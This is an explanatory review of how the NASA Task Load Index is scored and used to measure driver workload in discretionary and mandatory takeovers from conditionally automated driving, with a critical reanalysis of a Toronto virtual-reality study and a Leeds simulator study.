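# The NASA Task Load Index as a measure of driver workload in discretionary and mandatory takeovers from automated driving

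## The NASA-TLX questionnaire and the two kinds of takeover

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was after they have done it. It has six rating scales, called subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California developed it in the 1980s, mainly for aviation, and researchers now also use it in hospitals and cars. It measures perceived mental workload, which is the person's own judgment of the demand, rather than workload that an observer infers from the person's performance or bodily responses.

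In research on automated driving, the task being rated is often a takeover, in which control passes from the car's automation to the driver. A takeover is mandatory when the situation requires it, usually because the automation is about to reach a limit and the car has signalled this. It is discretionary when the driver chooses to take over although the automation could have continued. If drivers give the two kinds different scores, the cause may be the takeovers themselves, the way the questionnaire combines six ratings into one score, or something else that the experimenters changed along with the type of takeover.

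### Conditional automation and the steps of a takeover

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could). At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, as with adaptive cruise control. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the driver may look away and do a non-driving task, such as reading or texting, but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 and above, the car can bring itself to safety without the driver's help.

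Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues explain in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that UN Regulation 157 restricts conditional (Level 3) lane-keeping systems to settings such as access-controlled roads with a physical separation between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to safety. Poor weather, road works, tunnels, merges and night-time fall outside the permitted conditions, so drivers can expect regular requests to take over.

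Few if any Level 3 cars are on sale at the end of 2026. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW had followed Mercedes-Benz in dropping the option, and according to TechInsights (2026), China's road trials are not commercial launches. In naturalistic studies, which record everyday driving, researchers have begun to count how often drivers take over unasked, but a rate from Level 2 cars would not apply to Level 3, because Level 2 drivers must watch the road anyway. Takeover experiments mostly take place in simulators, and few participants can have used a real Level 3 car.

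In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) pieced together the usual takeover sequence from earlier schemes. The car requests a takeover and keeps driving while it waits for a response. The driver looks up, puts hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals, and steers or brakes. The automation switches off once the steering or braking passes a set threshold. The driver then has a limited time to respond to the situation ahead, and the transition ends when the car is running steadily under manual control.

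Two durations in this sequence matter for workload. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the automation reaches its limits. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver has resumed control. A technical report from the standards body ISO adds the time the driver then needs to handle the situation, and defines the margin as what remains of the budget after both. A driver with a budget of 10 seconds who starts to steer after 3, and needs another 4 to get round an obstacle, has a margin of 3 seconds. However, Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and found that the 2013 study which made "takeover" a common term used "takeover time" for the warning given in advance, which is the time budget. A "takeover time of seven seconds" can therefore mean either the time budget or the time the driver took to resume control.

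Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. For the doctoral thesis *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* at Delft University of Technology, Lu (2020) showed 34 people video clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and had them rebuild each scene by placing cars on a screen. Longer clips gave them a better idea of how many cars were around them, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 people chose a manoeuvre after each clip, and when a 9-second clip ended in a hazard, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. A driver who is steering two seconds after a takeover request is probably still working out the scene, so a short takeover time doesn't prove that the takeover was easy.

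Workload also depends on what happens before the takeover request. Lu tested 41 drivers in a simulator that, in one condition, told them to watch the road 12 seconds before a zebra crossing. It then issued a takeover request only if pedestrians crossed. The drivers reported a lower workload in this condition than when the takeover request came without the earlier prompt.

### How Hart and Staveland built the scale

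*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 chapter by Hart and Staveland that introduced the questionnaire, defines workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance, not as a property of the task. Hart and Staveland distinguish the load a situation imposes, the way the person and the machine respond, and the load the person experiences. They treat ratings as descriptions of the experienced load. Two drivers may get the same takeover request with the same time budget, and one may brake at once while the other checks the mirrors and changes lane. Their ratings can differ without either being wrong, even though the imposed demand was the same.

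Hart and Staveland had to deal with wide disagreement among people who rated "workload" on a single scale. Some raters think of time pressure, some of effort, and others of how well the task went, so two equal ratings can describe quite different experiences. Hart and Staveland therefore had people rate these components separately and combined the ratings by a rule.

To find the components, they collected ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The tasks included simple mental and manual control tasks, complex laboratory work, aircraft simulation and supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automatic system. Supervisory control was the closest of these to sitting in a Level 3 car. Within each experiment, they checked which ratings changed when the experimenters changed the task. They then pooled similar experiments into six categories and used correlation and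 regression to see how well the separate ratings predicted overall workload ratings. From this they chose six factors and a method of weighting them. Individuals defined workload differently, as expected, but the sources of load in the task predicted the overall ratings better than personal bias did.

Hart and Staveland caution in their chapter that people can report only what they noticed and still remember, and that each moment's experience gives way to the next. This matters for takeovers, which last seconds. If a driver fills in the questionnaire at the end of a half-hour drive, the rating has to cover both the takeover and the quiet stretch before it, when load is low. Hart and Staveland also warn that one very strong source of load can affect the ratings of everything else, which could happen when an alarm has just gone off.

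The scale also has no true zero or unit. Hart and Staveland think that absolute judgements across different types of task generally mean little, but that people agree fairly well on which of several tasks is most demanding. An experiment in which the same drivers rate both kinds of takeover therefore gives stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups, and much stronger evidence than a comparison of two studies.

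### From six ratings to one score

The respondent marks each subscale on a line that runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

| Subscale | What the respondent rates | 0 means | 100 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, looking and searching the task took | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace of events created | Low | High |
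| Performance | How successful the respondent was, and how satisfied with the result | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard the respondent had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well | Low | High |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed and annoyed the respondent felt, as against content and relaxed | Low | High |

A high performance rating means that the driver thinks the takeover went badly, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. The scale is reversed so that higher ratings indicate more load on all six scales, but drivers can easily miss this. A driver who was very pleased with a takeover should mark about 10, but one who reads the scale as a school grade will mark 90, raising the plain average of the six ratings by about 13 points.

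The original procedure has a second part. Six subscales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the respondent picks the one that mattered more to the workload of this task. The number of times a subscale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The weighted TLX is then

weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Many researchers leave out the comparisons and report the raw TLX, the plain average:

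raw score = sum of ratings / 6

Suppose a driver has just taken over at short notice and rates mental demand 70, physical demand 20, temporal demand 80, performance 40, effort 60 and frustration 50. In the paired comparisons, the driver chooses temporal demand five times, mental demand four times, effort three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never. The weighted sum is 4 × 70 + 0 × 20 + 5 × 80 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 50 = 990, and 990 / 15 gives a weighted score of 66. The six ratings add up to 320, and 320 / 6 gives a raw score of about 53.

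The weighted score is 13 points higher than the raw average, although both use the same ratings of the same takeover. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which is low in nearly any driving task. Its low rating pulls down the raw average but doesn't affect the weighted score, where its weight is zero. Some researchers drop a subscale that seems irrelevant, and dropping physical demand here would raise the raw average to 60. With these six ratings, different rankings of the subscales could produce weighted scores anywhere from 40 to 67.

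A score of 60 in one study and 50 in another may differ only because the studies used different versions of the form. Studies are even harder to compare when a paper reports "NASA-TLX" without stating the version. The weighted form also poses a problem within a single experiment. Respondents normally do the paired comparisons once for each type of task, and it is not obvious whether mandatory and discretionary takeovers are one type or two. If drivers weight the subscales separately for each, the totals can differ even when all six ratings are the same. The raw score avoids this problem, and the six separate ratings are more informative than either total, particularly as critics dispute what a single total measures.

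Researchers have other ways to gauge workload. Some questionnaires ask for one overall rating or for ratings of different components. In a detection-response task, the driver responds to repeated signals while driving, and slower or missed responses indicate higher cognitive load. Researchers also infer workload from physiological measures (heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size or brain activity) and from how steadily and promptly the driver steers and brakes.

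### Is it required, and who starts it?

A classification from Delft is useful for sorting takeovers. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) classify every change of control by whether it is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. Two options for each would make eight types, but they count six because they hold that automation has no preferences and only follows rules built into its software, so any transition it initiates is mandatory.

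| Required? | Who initiates? | In control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Driver | Driver | The driver switches off cruise control on a calm motorway |
| Yes | Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the automation has failed without a warning |
| No | Driver | Automation | The driver switches cruise control on |
| Yes | Driver | Automation | The driver falls ill and hands over control |
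| Yes | Automation | Driver | The car reaches a limit and issues a takeover request |
| Yes | Automation | Automation | The car brakes because the driver has not reacted to a hazard |

Lu and colleagues use "optional" where others write "discretionary". Of the six types, the three that end with the driver in control are takeovers. Whether a takeover is discretionary or mandatory is a separate distinction from whether the driver or the system initiates it. For example, if the automation fails silently and the car starts to drift towards the barrier, the driver has to take the wheel, so the takeover is mandatory even though the driver initiated it.

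The on-road experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues includes a milder case. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car that appeared to drive itself through traffic jams, while a hidden human drove it. The supposed system could follow only the main carriageway, so the assessors were responsible for taking over whenever the navigation showed their exit coming up. The route required the takeover, and the assessors had to begin it without a request from the system.

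Both distinctions plausibly affect workload. Lu and colleagues argue that whoever initiates a transition, and ends up in control, is usually prepared for it. A driver responding to a request may be unprepared. Whether the takeover is mandatory has more to do with urgency, because in a discretionary takeover the automation can normally keep driving until the driver is ready. Unpreparedness might raise ratings of mental demand, and urgency those of temporal demand, although a driver under pressure may well rate both high. Discretionary takeovers can also be difficult if the driver takes control at a bad moment, such as when following closely in a fast platoon of automated cars.

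Some takeovers are hard to classify under any scheme. If the car only suggests that the driver take over, Lu and colleagues still call the takeover driver-initiated, since the driver decides. Maggi and colleagues define the initiator as whoever requests the transition, and a suggestion is close to a request. A driver might also see a tunnel ahead and choose to take over before the car has signalled anything, even though the takeover would have been compulsory a few seconds later. Experimenters have to set a boundary, and the Toronto experiment that compared discretionary with mandatory takeovers has its own definitions of the two.

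The Delft scheme also describes what drivers are doing rather than what the level of automation permits. In a Level 3 car, one driver may watch the road the whole time while another sleeps, and Lu and colleagues place them in different driving states. The assessors in the Dutch traffic jams were free to look away but generally stayed attentive. Taking over from that state is a smaller change than taking over while reading a book, whether the takeover is discretionary or mandatory.

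Takeovers requested by the car differ from takeovers chosen by the driver both in whether they are necessary and in who initiates them. If the mandatory takeovers score higher, drivers may have minded being forced to take over or being surprised by the request. Separating these explanations requires a third condition, in which the driver has to take over but the car makes no request.

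## The Toronto experiment comparing discretionary and mandatory takeovers

Ansar and Farooq (2024) compared the two types of takeover in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*. They recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in a simulator at Toronto Metropolitan University and collected NASA-TLX ratings for both types. The ratings hardly differed. The group that did both types reported marginally lower load for discretionary takeovers. In the two groups that did only one type, the median ratings were almost identical, though the discretionary ratings were more spread out. Ansar and Farooq still suggest that mandatory takeovers are inherently more demanding, which they infer from regressions of the scores rather than from the comparison itself.

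### What the drivers did

Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat at a driving rig. In the mandatory condition, the car met something its automation could not handle, such as a broken-down car ahead, and issued a takeover request with sound and a visual signal. The driver pulled a trigger behind the steering wheel to take control and then had to change lanes to get past. In the discretionary condition, the car made no request, and drivers took control if and when they wanted to drive. Ansar and Farooq acknowledge that drivers sometimes have to start a required takeover without a request, but they left that case out, so the system initiated every mandatory takeover and the driver initiated every discretionary one.

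One group of participants met only discretionary takeovers, a second met only mandatory ones, and a third met a mixture, half of each. Within every group, the experimenters also varied four conditions:

- whether the driver had a non-driving task (which they call multitasking)
- clear or rainy weather
- day or night
- heavy or light traffic

Two levels of each make 16 combinations. Each group covered all 16, but each participant drove only four, picked at random. *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq, 2023) reports an earlier study that used the same simulator and scenarios and supplied some of the data. Drives in that study lasted about five minutes, and for the non-driving task participants read a virtual newspaper or played a maze game on a virtual phone.

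Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each scenario. In describing their regressions, Ansar and Farooq write that participants answered after each "experimental session", which could mean once per half-hour visit, but one rating per scenario fits the amount of data better. If the drives were as long as in the earlier study, each rating covers about five minutes, and the newspaper or the maze game may have influenced the score as much as the takeover did. Ansar and Farooq analyse a single normalized score, which appears to run from 0 to 1. They do not state whether it comes from the weighted or the raw TLX, and they do not report the six subscales. If mandatory takeovers raised temporal demand while discretionary ones raised mental demand, the single score would not show this difference.

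### How many takeovers the ratings cover

If 104 people each drove four scenarios, there should be 416 drives, not 304. The three groups contributed 104, 100 and 100 observations, a total that 76 people would produce if each drove four scenarios.

The earlier data probably explain most of the gap, since about a third of the 304 observations came from previous campaigns. In the first wave of the study by Ansar and colleagues, 47 people drove four random scenarios each, for a total of 188 drives. About 90 of those drives involved handing control to the automation, which leaves roughly 98 that involved taking it back, or about two per person. Those 98 are close to a third of 304. If the other 57 people drove four scenarios each, the total would be 326, which is still 22 too many but much closer. Some people would then have contributed twice as many ratings as others.

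The number of mandatory takeovers is also unclear. The description of the design gives 152, made up of 100 from the mandatory group and 52 from the mixed group. The analysis of driving stability includes only 133. The regressions seem to include fewer still, and their sample size follows from two measures of model fit that Ansar and Farooq report, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both penalize a model for its number of parameters, k, and with n observations they differ by a known amount:

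BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2)

The mandatory regression has 8 parameters and a difference of 21.74, so n is 112. The regression on all takeovers has 12 parameters and a difference of 42.91, so n is 264. That leaves 152 discretionary observations, the same number as in the design. Forty mandatory observations are therefore missing from the regressions, and the paper gives no reason. Ansar and Farooq excluded drives that ended in a crash when they modelled how fast people responded. If they did the same here, the mandatory regression omits the takeovers that went worst, which drivers would probably have rated as the most demanding.

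The discretionary data have a different problem, because they may include ratings of drives without a takeover. Drivers could switch back and forth within a drive, so the stability analysis has 109 first takeovers, 37 second takeovers and 14 later ones. If the 152 discretionary observations are drives, 43 of them may have contained no takeover. This could easily happen when drivers are free to choose. In 43 of the 172 drives that Ansar and colleagues analysed, the driver never handed control to the automation. A NASA-TLX rating of such a drive would describe ordinary driving.

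### No reported test of the difference in load

Ansar and Farooq compare reported load in violin plots, which show the distribution of scores with the median and quartiles marked. They describe the differences in words but give neither the median values nor a significance test for takeover type. They did run exploratory tests on more than 350 differences across ten measures, of which 114 were significant. In discussing the workload results, they mention gender, education, driving experience and licence category, but not takeover type. The regression on all takeovers also omits takeover type, though one more coefficient would have estimated the difference in load with the other predictors held constant.

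The experiment makes a large difference in overall reported load unlikely, but it could easily have missed a difference of 5 points on a 0–100 scale. The fit statistics of the regressions imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 24 points on that scale. The mixed group provided 52 ratings of each type, so if the ratings were independent, a difference would have to reach about 9 points to be statistically significant. Between the two single-type groups, with 100 ratings each, the threshold would be about 7 points.

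The mix of drivers also differed somewhat between the two types of takeover. Students made 55% of their takeovers in the discretionary condition, compared with 33% for employed people. People with a master's degree made about 47% of the discretionary takeovers and 28% of the mandatory ones, and they tended to report lower load, which would make discretionary takeovers look easier than they were. However, people with under two years' driving experience, who reported higher load, were also more common in the discretionary data (about 26% against 18%). Based on the coefficients from the regression on all takeovers, these two imbalances would shift the comparison by about −0.015 and +0.010 respectively, so they nearly cancel out. The sample as a whole is young and educated. Students made about three quarters of the takeovers, and people aged 40 or over made only 20 of the 304.

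The mixed group's ratings deserve more weight than the comparison between the other two groups because its members rated both types of takeover. People who experienced only one type may have rated a typical takeover near the middle of the scale, whichever type it was, so the two groups' medians could match even if one type were harder. The mixed group's ratings differed slightly in the expected direction. But Ansar and Farooq do not report how each person's ratings changed between types, which a mixed group is best suited to show.

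The researchers interpret the wider spread in the discretionary group as a sign of more diverse experiences. This is plausible given the design, because a mandatory takeover presents every driver with nearly the same problem, whereas in the discretionary condition each driver decides whether to use the automation, when to take over and how often. One driver may take over once on an empty road and another three times in traffic, so the two would be rating different tasks on the same form.

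### The driving differed much more than the ratings

Ansar and Farooq also measured how the car moved in the four seconds after each takeover, recording its motion ten times a second. They calculated a lateral index from how unevenly the car moved sideways, and a longitudinal index from how much its acceleration fluctuated. They call these stability indices, but higher values mean less stable driving. For the first takeover of each type, the averages were:

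| Measure | Discretionary (109 takeovers) | Mandatory (133 takeovers) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 23.66 m/s (85 km/h) | 21.04 m/s (76 km/h) |
| Acceleration | −0.50 m/s² | −0.94 m/s² |
| Longitudinal instability | 0.84 | 1.45 |
| Lateral instability | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Mandatory and discretionary takeovers differed by more than one standard deviation on both instability indices, a big effect for a behavioural experiment. Drivers slowed down almost twice as hard after a mandatory takeover as after a discretionary one, and the car moved much less smoothly in both directions.

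Much of this follows from the task, because a driver who has to get round a broken-down car must brake or swerve. The indices would rise even if a calm expert were driving, so they cannot separate poor control from a necessary manoeuvre. Ansar and Farooq suggest that drivers may have struggled with the abrupt shift to manual control, but testing this would require discretionary takeovers followed by the same lane change. Their account of variability is also inconsistent. In the results, speed and stability vary more after mandatory takeovers, but in the concluding discussion they attribute the greater variability to discretionary ones.

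The mandatory condition required a sudden response and an evasive manoeuvre, which showed clearly in the car's movements, yet the median questionnaire ratings were almost the same in both conditions. The data fit two explanations. Drivers may not have found the manoeuvre very demanding, since they knew in advance what would happen and what they had to do, or a few hard seconds may have had little influence on a rating of five minutes.

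Reported workload also had little relation to response time. For mandatory takeovers, Ansar and Farooq measured the time from the request until the driver pulled the trigger, which averaged 2.63 seconds. Because participants were expecting a request, the researchers multiplied this average by 1.35, a correction from earlier work on road design, to estimate the response time of a surprised driver. They treated times above the result, 3.55 seconds, as unsafe. They then trained a neural network to predict whether a time was safe or unsafe from ten variables, including the TLX score, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each variable raised or lowered the network's prediction.

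The TLX score had a mean SHAP value of 0.036, the smallest in magnitude of the ten variables, compared with 0.708 for previous experience of a control transition and 1.145 for 5 to 10 years' driving experience. The TLX score's contributions also varied less than those of any other variable, so its mean was near zero because the contributions were small throughout, not because large positive and negative ones cancelled out.

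This is weak evidence about the questionnaire because the network predicted poorly. Its concordance index (the share of pairs of cases a model orders correctly) was 0.587 on unseen data, and guessing would give 0.5. A simpler model that used seven variables but not the TLX score reached 0.69. The drivers also gave their ratings after the drive, so a slow response could have affected the rating as easily as the reverse.

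### What the regressions show

Ansar and Farooq fitted three linear regressions to the normalized TLX score: one for discretionary takeovers, one for mandatory takeovers and one for all takeovers. Researchers disagree on whether TLX scores are suitable for averaging and regression. Each coefficient estimates how the score changes with one predictor while the others stay the same. For a yes-or-no predictor, a coefficient of 0.1 means that the score is a tenth of the scale higher for "yes" than for "no". The table gives the main coefficients, with t-values in brackets. A t-value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a dash means that the predictor is not in that model.

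| Predictor | Discretionary | Mandatory | All takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-driving task | 0.123 (4.19) | – | 0.07 (2.65) |
| Lateral instability | 0.304 (2.45) | 0.106 (1.31) | 0.23 (3.68) |
| External locus of control | 0.312 (3.85) | – | 0.20 (2.91) |
| Familiar with automated vehicles | −0.059 (−1.59) | 0.104 (2.33) | – |
| Has ridden an automated shuttle | −0.153 (−3.56) | 0.248 (3.67) | – |
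| Under 2 years' driving experience | 0.173 (4.99) | – | 0.13 (3.45) |
| Master's degree | −0.109 (−3.28) | −0.093 (−2.07) | −0.08 (−3.26) |
| Aged 40–60 | −0.425 (−2.38) | – | – |
| Daytime | – | 0.099 (2.04) | 0.08 (2.56) |
| Heavy traffic at night | 0.054 (1.68) | 0.133 (2.41) | 0.14 (3.81) |
| R-squared | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The models also include some weaker demographic predictors. Two of the models include whether a takeover came first, second or later in the drive, which is relevant to whether workload builds up over repeated takeovers.

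R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for. At 0.56, it is more than twice as high for the discretionary model as for the mandatory one. The discretionary model has more predictors, but the gap remains after the standard adjustment for their number (0.53 against 0.20). Reported load in discretionary takeovers seems to depend more on who is driving and under what conditions, which fits the wider spread of the ratings. However, the 0.56 may be inflated because each driver gave several ratings. A few personal characteristics can nearly identify individual drivers, so a model that includes them may partly fit those particular drivers and predict new drivers' ratings less well.

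The result for the non-driving task is the most trustworthy, because the experimenters assigned the task at random and in equal proportions. In discretionary takeovers, it raised the score by 0.123, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Its absence from the mandatory model does not by itself mean that it had no effect there. However, if the 0.07 for all takeovers is an average of the effects in 152 discretionary and 112 mandatory observations, the mandatory effect can be roughly estimated as close to zero.

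The non-driving task, a newspaper or a maze game, added to the load of discretionary takeovers but not mandatory ones. Perhaps the request and the obstacle dominated the mandatory ratings, leaving the earlier activity with little effect. Hart and Staveland warned that one strong source of load can do this. Drivers in the discretionary condition, by contrast, had to divide their attention between the task and deciding whether to take over. The task may also have changed how they used the automation. Ansar and colleagues found that drivers handed control to the automation in 82% of drives with a non-driving task and 68% of drives without one. The discretionary drives with and without the task may therefore have differed in how much automated driving they contained, as well as in what the driver did during it.

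Weather does not appear in any of the three models, but lighting and traffic do. The mandatory model has one term for daytime and another for heavy traffic at night, so the baseline is a night drive in light traffic. Reported workload was about 0.10 higher than this baseline by day and 0.13 higher at night in heavy traffic. In the discretionary model, the term for heavy traffic at night is less than half as large and is not statistically significant.

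The coefficient for lateral instability is significant for discretionary takeovers (0.304) but not for mandatory ones (0.106), though chance could easily produce the difference. The t-values imply standard errors of about 0.12 and 0.08, so the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.15. This is weak evidence that drivers notice an unsteady car only when they have chosen to take over. In both models, drivers whose cars moved less steadily tended to report more load. An unsteady car may make driving feel harder, or drivers who are already struggling may steer less steadily.

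Locus of control is a personality measure of how far people attribute what happens to them to themselves (internal) rather than to outside forces (external). Going from the internal to the external end of the scale raised the discretionary score by about 0.31, one of the largest effects in the model. Ansar and Farooq reason that people who feel in command of events experience less load. That explanation makes sense for a takeover that depends entirely on the driver's own decision. The mandatory model leaves out locus of control, and they give no estimate of its effect there.

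### Experience with automated vehicles

Ansar and Farooq's abstract and regression table give conflicting results for prior experience. The abstract says that familiarity and experience with automated vehicles reduced the load of discretionary takeovers but had no significant effect on mandatory ones. In the table, both predictors have significant positive coefficients for mandatory takeovers (0.104 for familiarity and 0.248 for having ridden an automated shuttle), meaning that people with this experience reported more load. For discretionary takeovers, the reduction is significant only for shuttle riders (−0.153). The table marks the coefficient for familiarity (−0.059) as not significant at the 10% level. Both accounts appear in the preprint's only version, dated 25 February 2024.

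In their concluding discussion, Ansar and Farooq call it unexpected that experience did not relieve the load of mandatory takeovers, but they do not mention that the load was higher with experience. If the increase is real, it may be because people who have ridden a self-driving shuttle without trouble expect the same of a car, and find it more jarring when they have to take over. Shuttle riders might also differ from other participants in ways that the model does not capture. The paper does not report how many shuttle riders took part, so a few people may account for the result.

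On the published figures, random error is less likely to explain the shuttle result than most of the other results. The two shuttle coefficients differ by 0.40, about five standard errors, but those standard errors are probably too small. The regression has an error term for each observation but none for each driver, so it treats three ratings from one driver like ratings from three different drivers. Shuttle experience does not change between drives, so a second rating from the same driver adds much less information about the effect of that experience than a rating from a new driver.

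How much the published standard errors are understated depends on how similar each person's ratings are. If each driver gave three ratings and any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard errors for personal characteristics would be about 1.4 times as large as the published ones. The t-value for familiarity in mandatory takeovers would fall from 2.33 to about 1.65 and no longer be significant. The shuttle coefficients would remain significant, with t-values of about 2.6 and −2.5. The coefficient for people aged 40 to 60 would lose its significance. It is the largest in the table, at −0.425, but it comes from only about 11 discretionary observations, perhaps from three or four people. The result for the non-driving task is less affected, because the task varied between drives by the same person.

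Ansar and Farooq also used the exploratory tests to help choose predictors for the regressions, which they then fitted to the same data. Predictors that looked strong by chance in the tests were more likely to get into a model and look strong there too, and the t-values are not corrected for this.

### Are mandatory takeovers inherently more demanding?

Because experience brought no benefit, Ansar and Farooq infer that mandatory takeovers "inherently demand a higher level of cognitive engagement and readiness". They suggest that when a driver must intervene immediately, the urgency may outweigh anything gained from familiarity.

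This does not follow, because whether experience reduces load is separate from how high the load is. Experience might fail to help because a task is overwhelming, or because it is simple and leaves little room to improve. Showing that mandatory takeovers are more demanding would require higher ratings for them, but the ratings were barely higher in the mixed group and almost identical in the other two.

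The difference between the regression constants, 0.27 for mandatory takeovers and 0.192 for discretionary ones, is not an estimate of the difference between the two types of takeover. A constant is the predicted score when every predictor in the model is zero, and the two models contain different predictors. For example, the mandatory constant applies to a night drive in light traffic at any level of locus of control, while the discretionary constant applies to drivers at the internal end of that scale.

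Taken at face value, the coefficients for experience count against the inference that the difference in workload between mandatory and discretionary takeovers is inherent, because they suggest that it depends heavily on who is driving. They imply that the extra load of a mandatory takeover was about 0.40 larger for people who had ridden a shuttle than for those who had not. If the two types of takeover scored about the same overall, people who had never ridden a shuttle must have found discretionary takeovers at least as demanding as mandatory ones.

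Ansar and Farooq could learn more from the same data by fitting one model to all the takeovers, with a term for takeover type, a term for each driver, and interactions to test whether experience or a non-driving task has a different effect in each type. The model would estimate the difference in workload between the two types, with a margin of error. It would not identify the cause, because the mandatory takeovers also came with a warning, time pressure and an obstacle to avoid, and the discretionary ones had none of these. A driver who rated the mandatory takeover higher might have been reacting to any of the three, and would perhaps have given the same rating after choosing to take over just before having to steer round a broken-down car.

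## The Leeds experiment on who starts the takeover

*Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) describes a University of Leeds experiment in which drivers reported slightly higher workload when they started the takeover themselves than when the car requested it. The average ratings were 4.80 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 10. One might expect the opposite, since drivers who start a takeover can pick the moment. Drivers had to take over in both cases and never had a deadline, so the experiment varied who started the takeover but not whether it was required. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the ratings do not come from the NASA-TLX, which the drivers also filled in.

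### Twelve trials at a desktop simulator

Sixteen people aged 27 to 45 sat at a simulator with a single screen and a gaming steering wheel, and each drove 12 trials on a three-lane motorway. Each trial began with about five minutes of automated driving, during which the driver searched a series of arrow clusters on a laptop for the arrow pointing up. The laptop stood to one side, so drivers could not do the task and watch the road at the same time.

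In half of the trials, a recorded voice then told the driver to take over. In the other half, there was no message, and drivers were instructed to take over after completing 280 searches. The laptop displayed how many were left. In both cases, drivers requested control by holding the wheel and pressing a button. They regained only the steering, while adaptive cruise control kept controlling the speed. *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, adds that drivers knew the car would stay safely in its lane however long they waited. The simulated system was therefore closer to Level 4 than to the Level 3 systems that set a time budget.

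Events after the handover could also affect the ratings, because drivers rated the whole trial, which lasted about seven minutes. For 2, 7 or 15 seconds after the handover, drivers kept their lane with one of four handover designs. Two designs guided the wheel strongly, one intervened only near the lane markings, and one gave no help. A message on the road then told the driver to change lanes, sometimes with another car in the blind spot. The simulator had no side mirrors, but two of the designs stiffened the wheel if a car was there. In the trials with a recorded request, the crash rate was 47% when the message came after 2 seconds and 17% when it came after 15. After changing lanes, drivers continued for 15 seconds, returned to the middle lane, let go of the wheel and gave their ratings.

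A crash could easily affect the rating more than the takeover did. Who started the takeover had no significant effect on how people handled the lane change. But Maggi and colleagues only partly balanced the blind-spot cars across the two kinds of trial, and a few extra in the driver-initiated trials might have been enough to raise the average rating by 0.38.

### A difference at the edge of significance

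The main analysis was a repeated-measures ANOVA, which compares each driver's ratings in one condition with the same driver's ratings in the other. It gave F(1,15) = 4.60 and p = .049. With 16 drivers, F has to exceed 4.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so slightly different ratings from one driver could have made the result non-significant. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of almost zero to about 0.76 points. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 100, the average difference is about 4 points, which is too small for Ansar and Farooq to have reliably detected in Toronto.

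The paper's table of pairwise comparisons gives a second, conflicting set of statistics for the workload difference, t(126) = 1.15 and, again, p = .049. That t-value corresponds to a p-value of about .25. The t-value is correct for a test that treats the two sets of 64 ratings as coming from different groups of people. The reported p-value seems to come from the ANOVA, as do those in several other rows of the table. Maggi repeats the mismatch in the thesis.

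The ANOVA suits the design better than the other analysis because the same people rated both kinds of takeover, and some people consistently give higher ratings than others. The result is therefore probably not a miscalculation. But Maggi and colleagues tested many other outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a p-value of .049 is weak evidence.

Other features of the trials may have mattered more than who started the takeover. Among the trials with a recorded request, average workload was 4.19 when the lane change came after 2 seconds, 5.03 after 7 seconds and 4.06 after 15 seconds. This range is more than twice the difference between driver-initiated and system-initiated takeovers, but it was not statistically significant (p = .13). Maggi suggests that after 7 seconds drivers were still getting back into driving when the instruction to change lanes interrupted them.

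### Why the NASA-TLX could not test it

The researchers used the NASA-TLX to compare the four handover designs, so drivers filled it in only after each set of three consecutive trials with the same design. Each form therefore covered one design and about 21 minutes of driving. The scores did not differ significantly between designs, and none was significantly above the middle of the scale.

These forms could not show whether workload changes when the driver, rather than the system, starts the takeover, because each form covered three trials that included both kinds. The degrees of freedom in the paper's tables fit one average per driver for each combination of handover design and kind of takeover. Those averages require at least one takeover of each kind in every set of three trials, so each form covered either two driver-initiated takeovers and one system-initiated takeover, or the reverse.

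Suppose that starting a takeover adds 0.38 points to the workload of a trial, and that a driver's rating of three trials is the average of their workloads. A set with two driver-initiated takeovers would then score only 0.13 points higher than a set with one, a third of the effect on a single trial. Each driver filled in only four forms, each for a different handover design, so an analyst could not tell this small difference from an effect of the design.

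Maggi and colleagues could have tested the difference by giving the NASA-TLX after every trial, which would have required each driver to fill in twelve forms instead of four, or by using only one kind of takeover in each set of three trials. The six subscales could then have shown whether drivers felt that they had thought, steered or tried harder.

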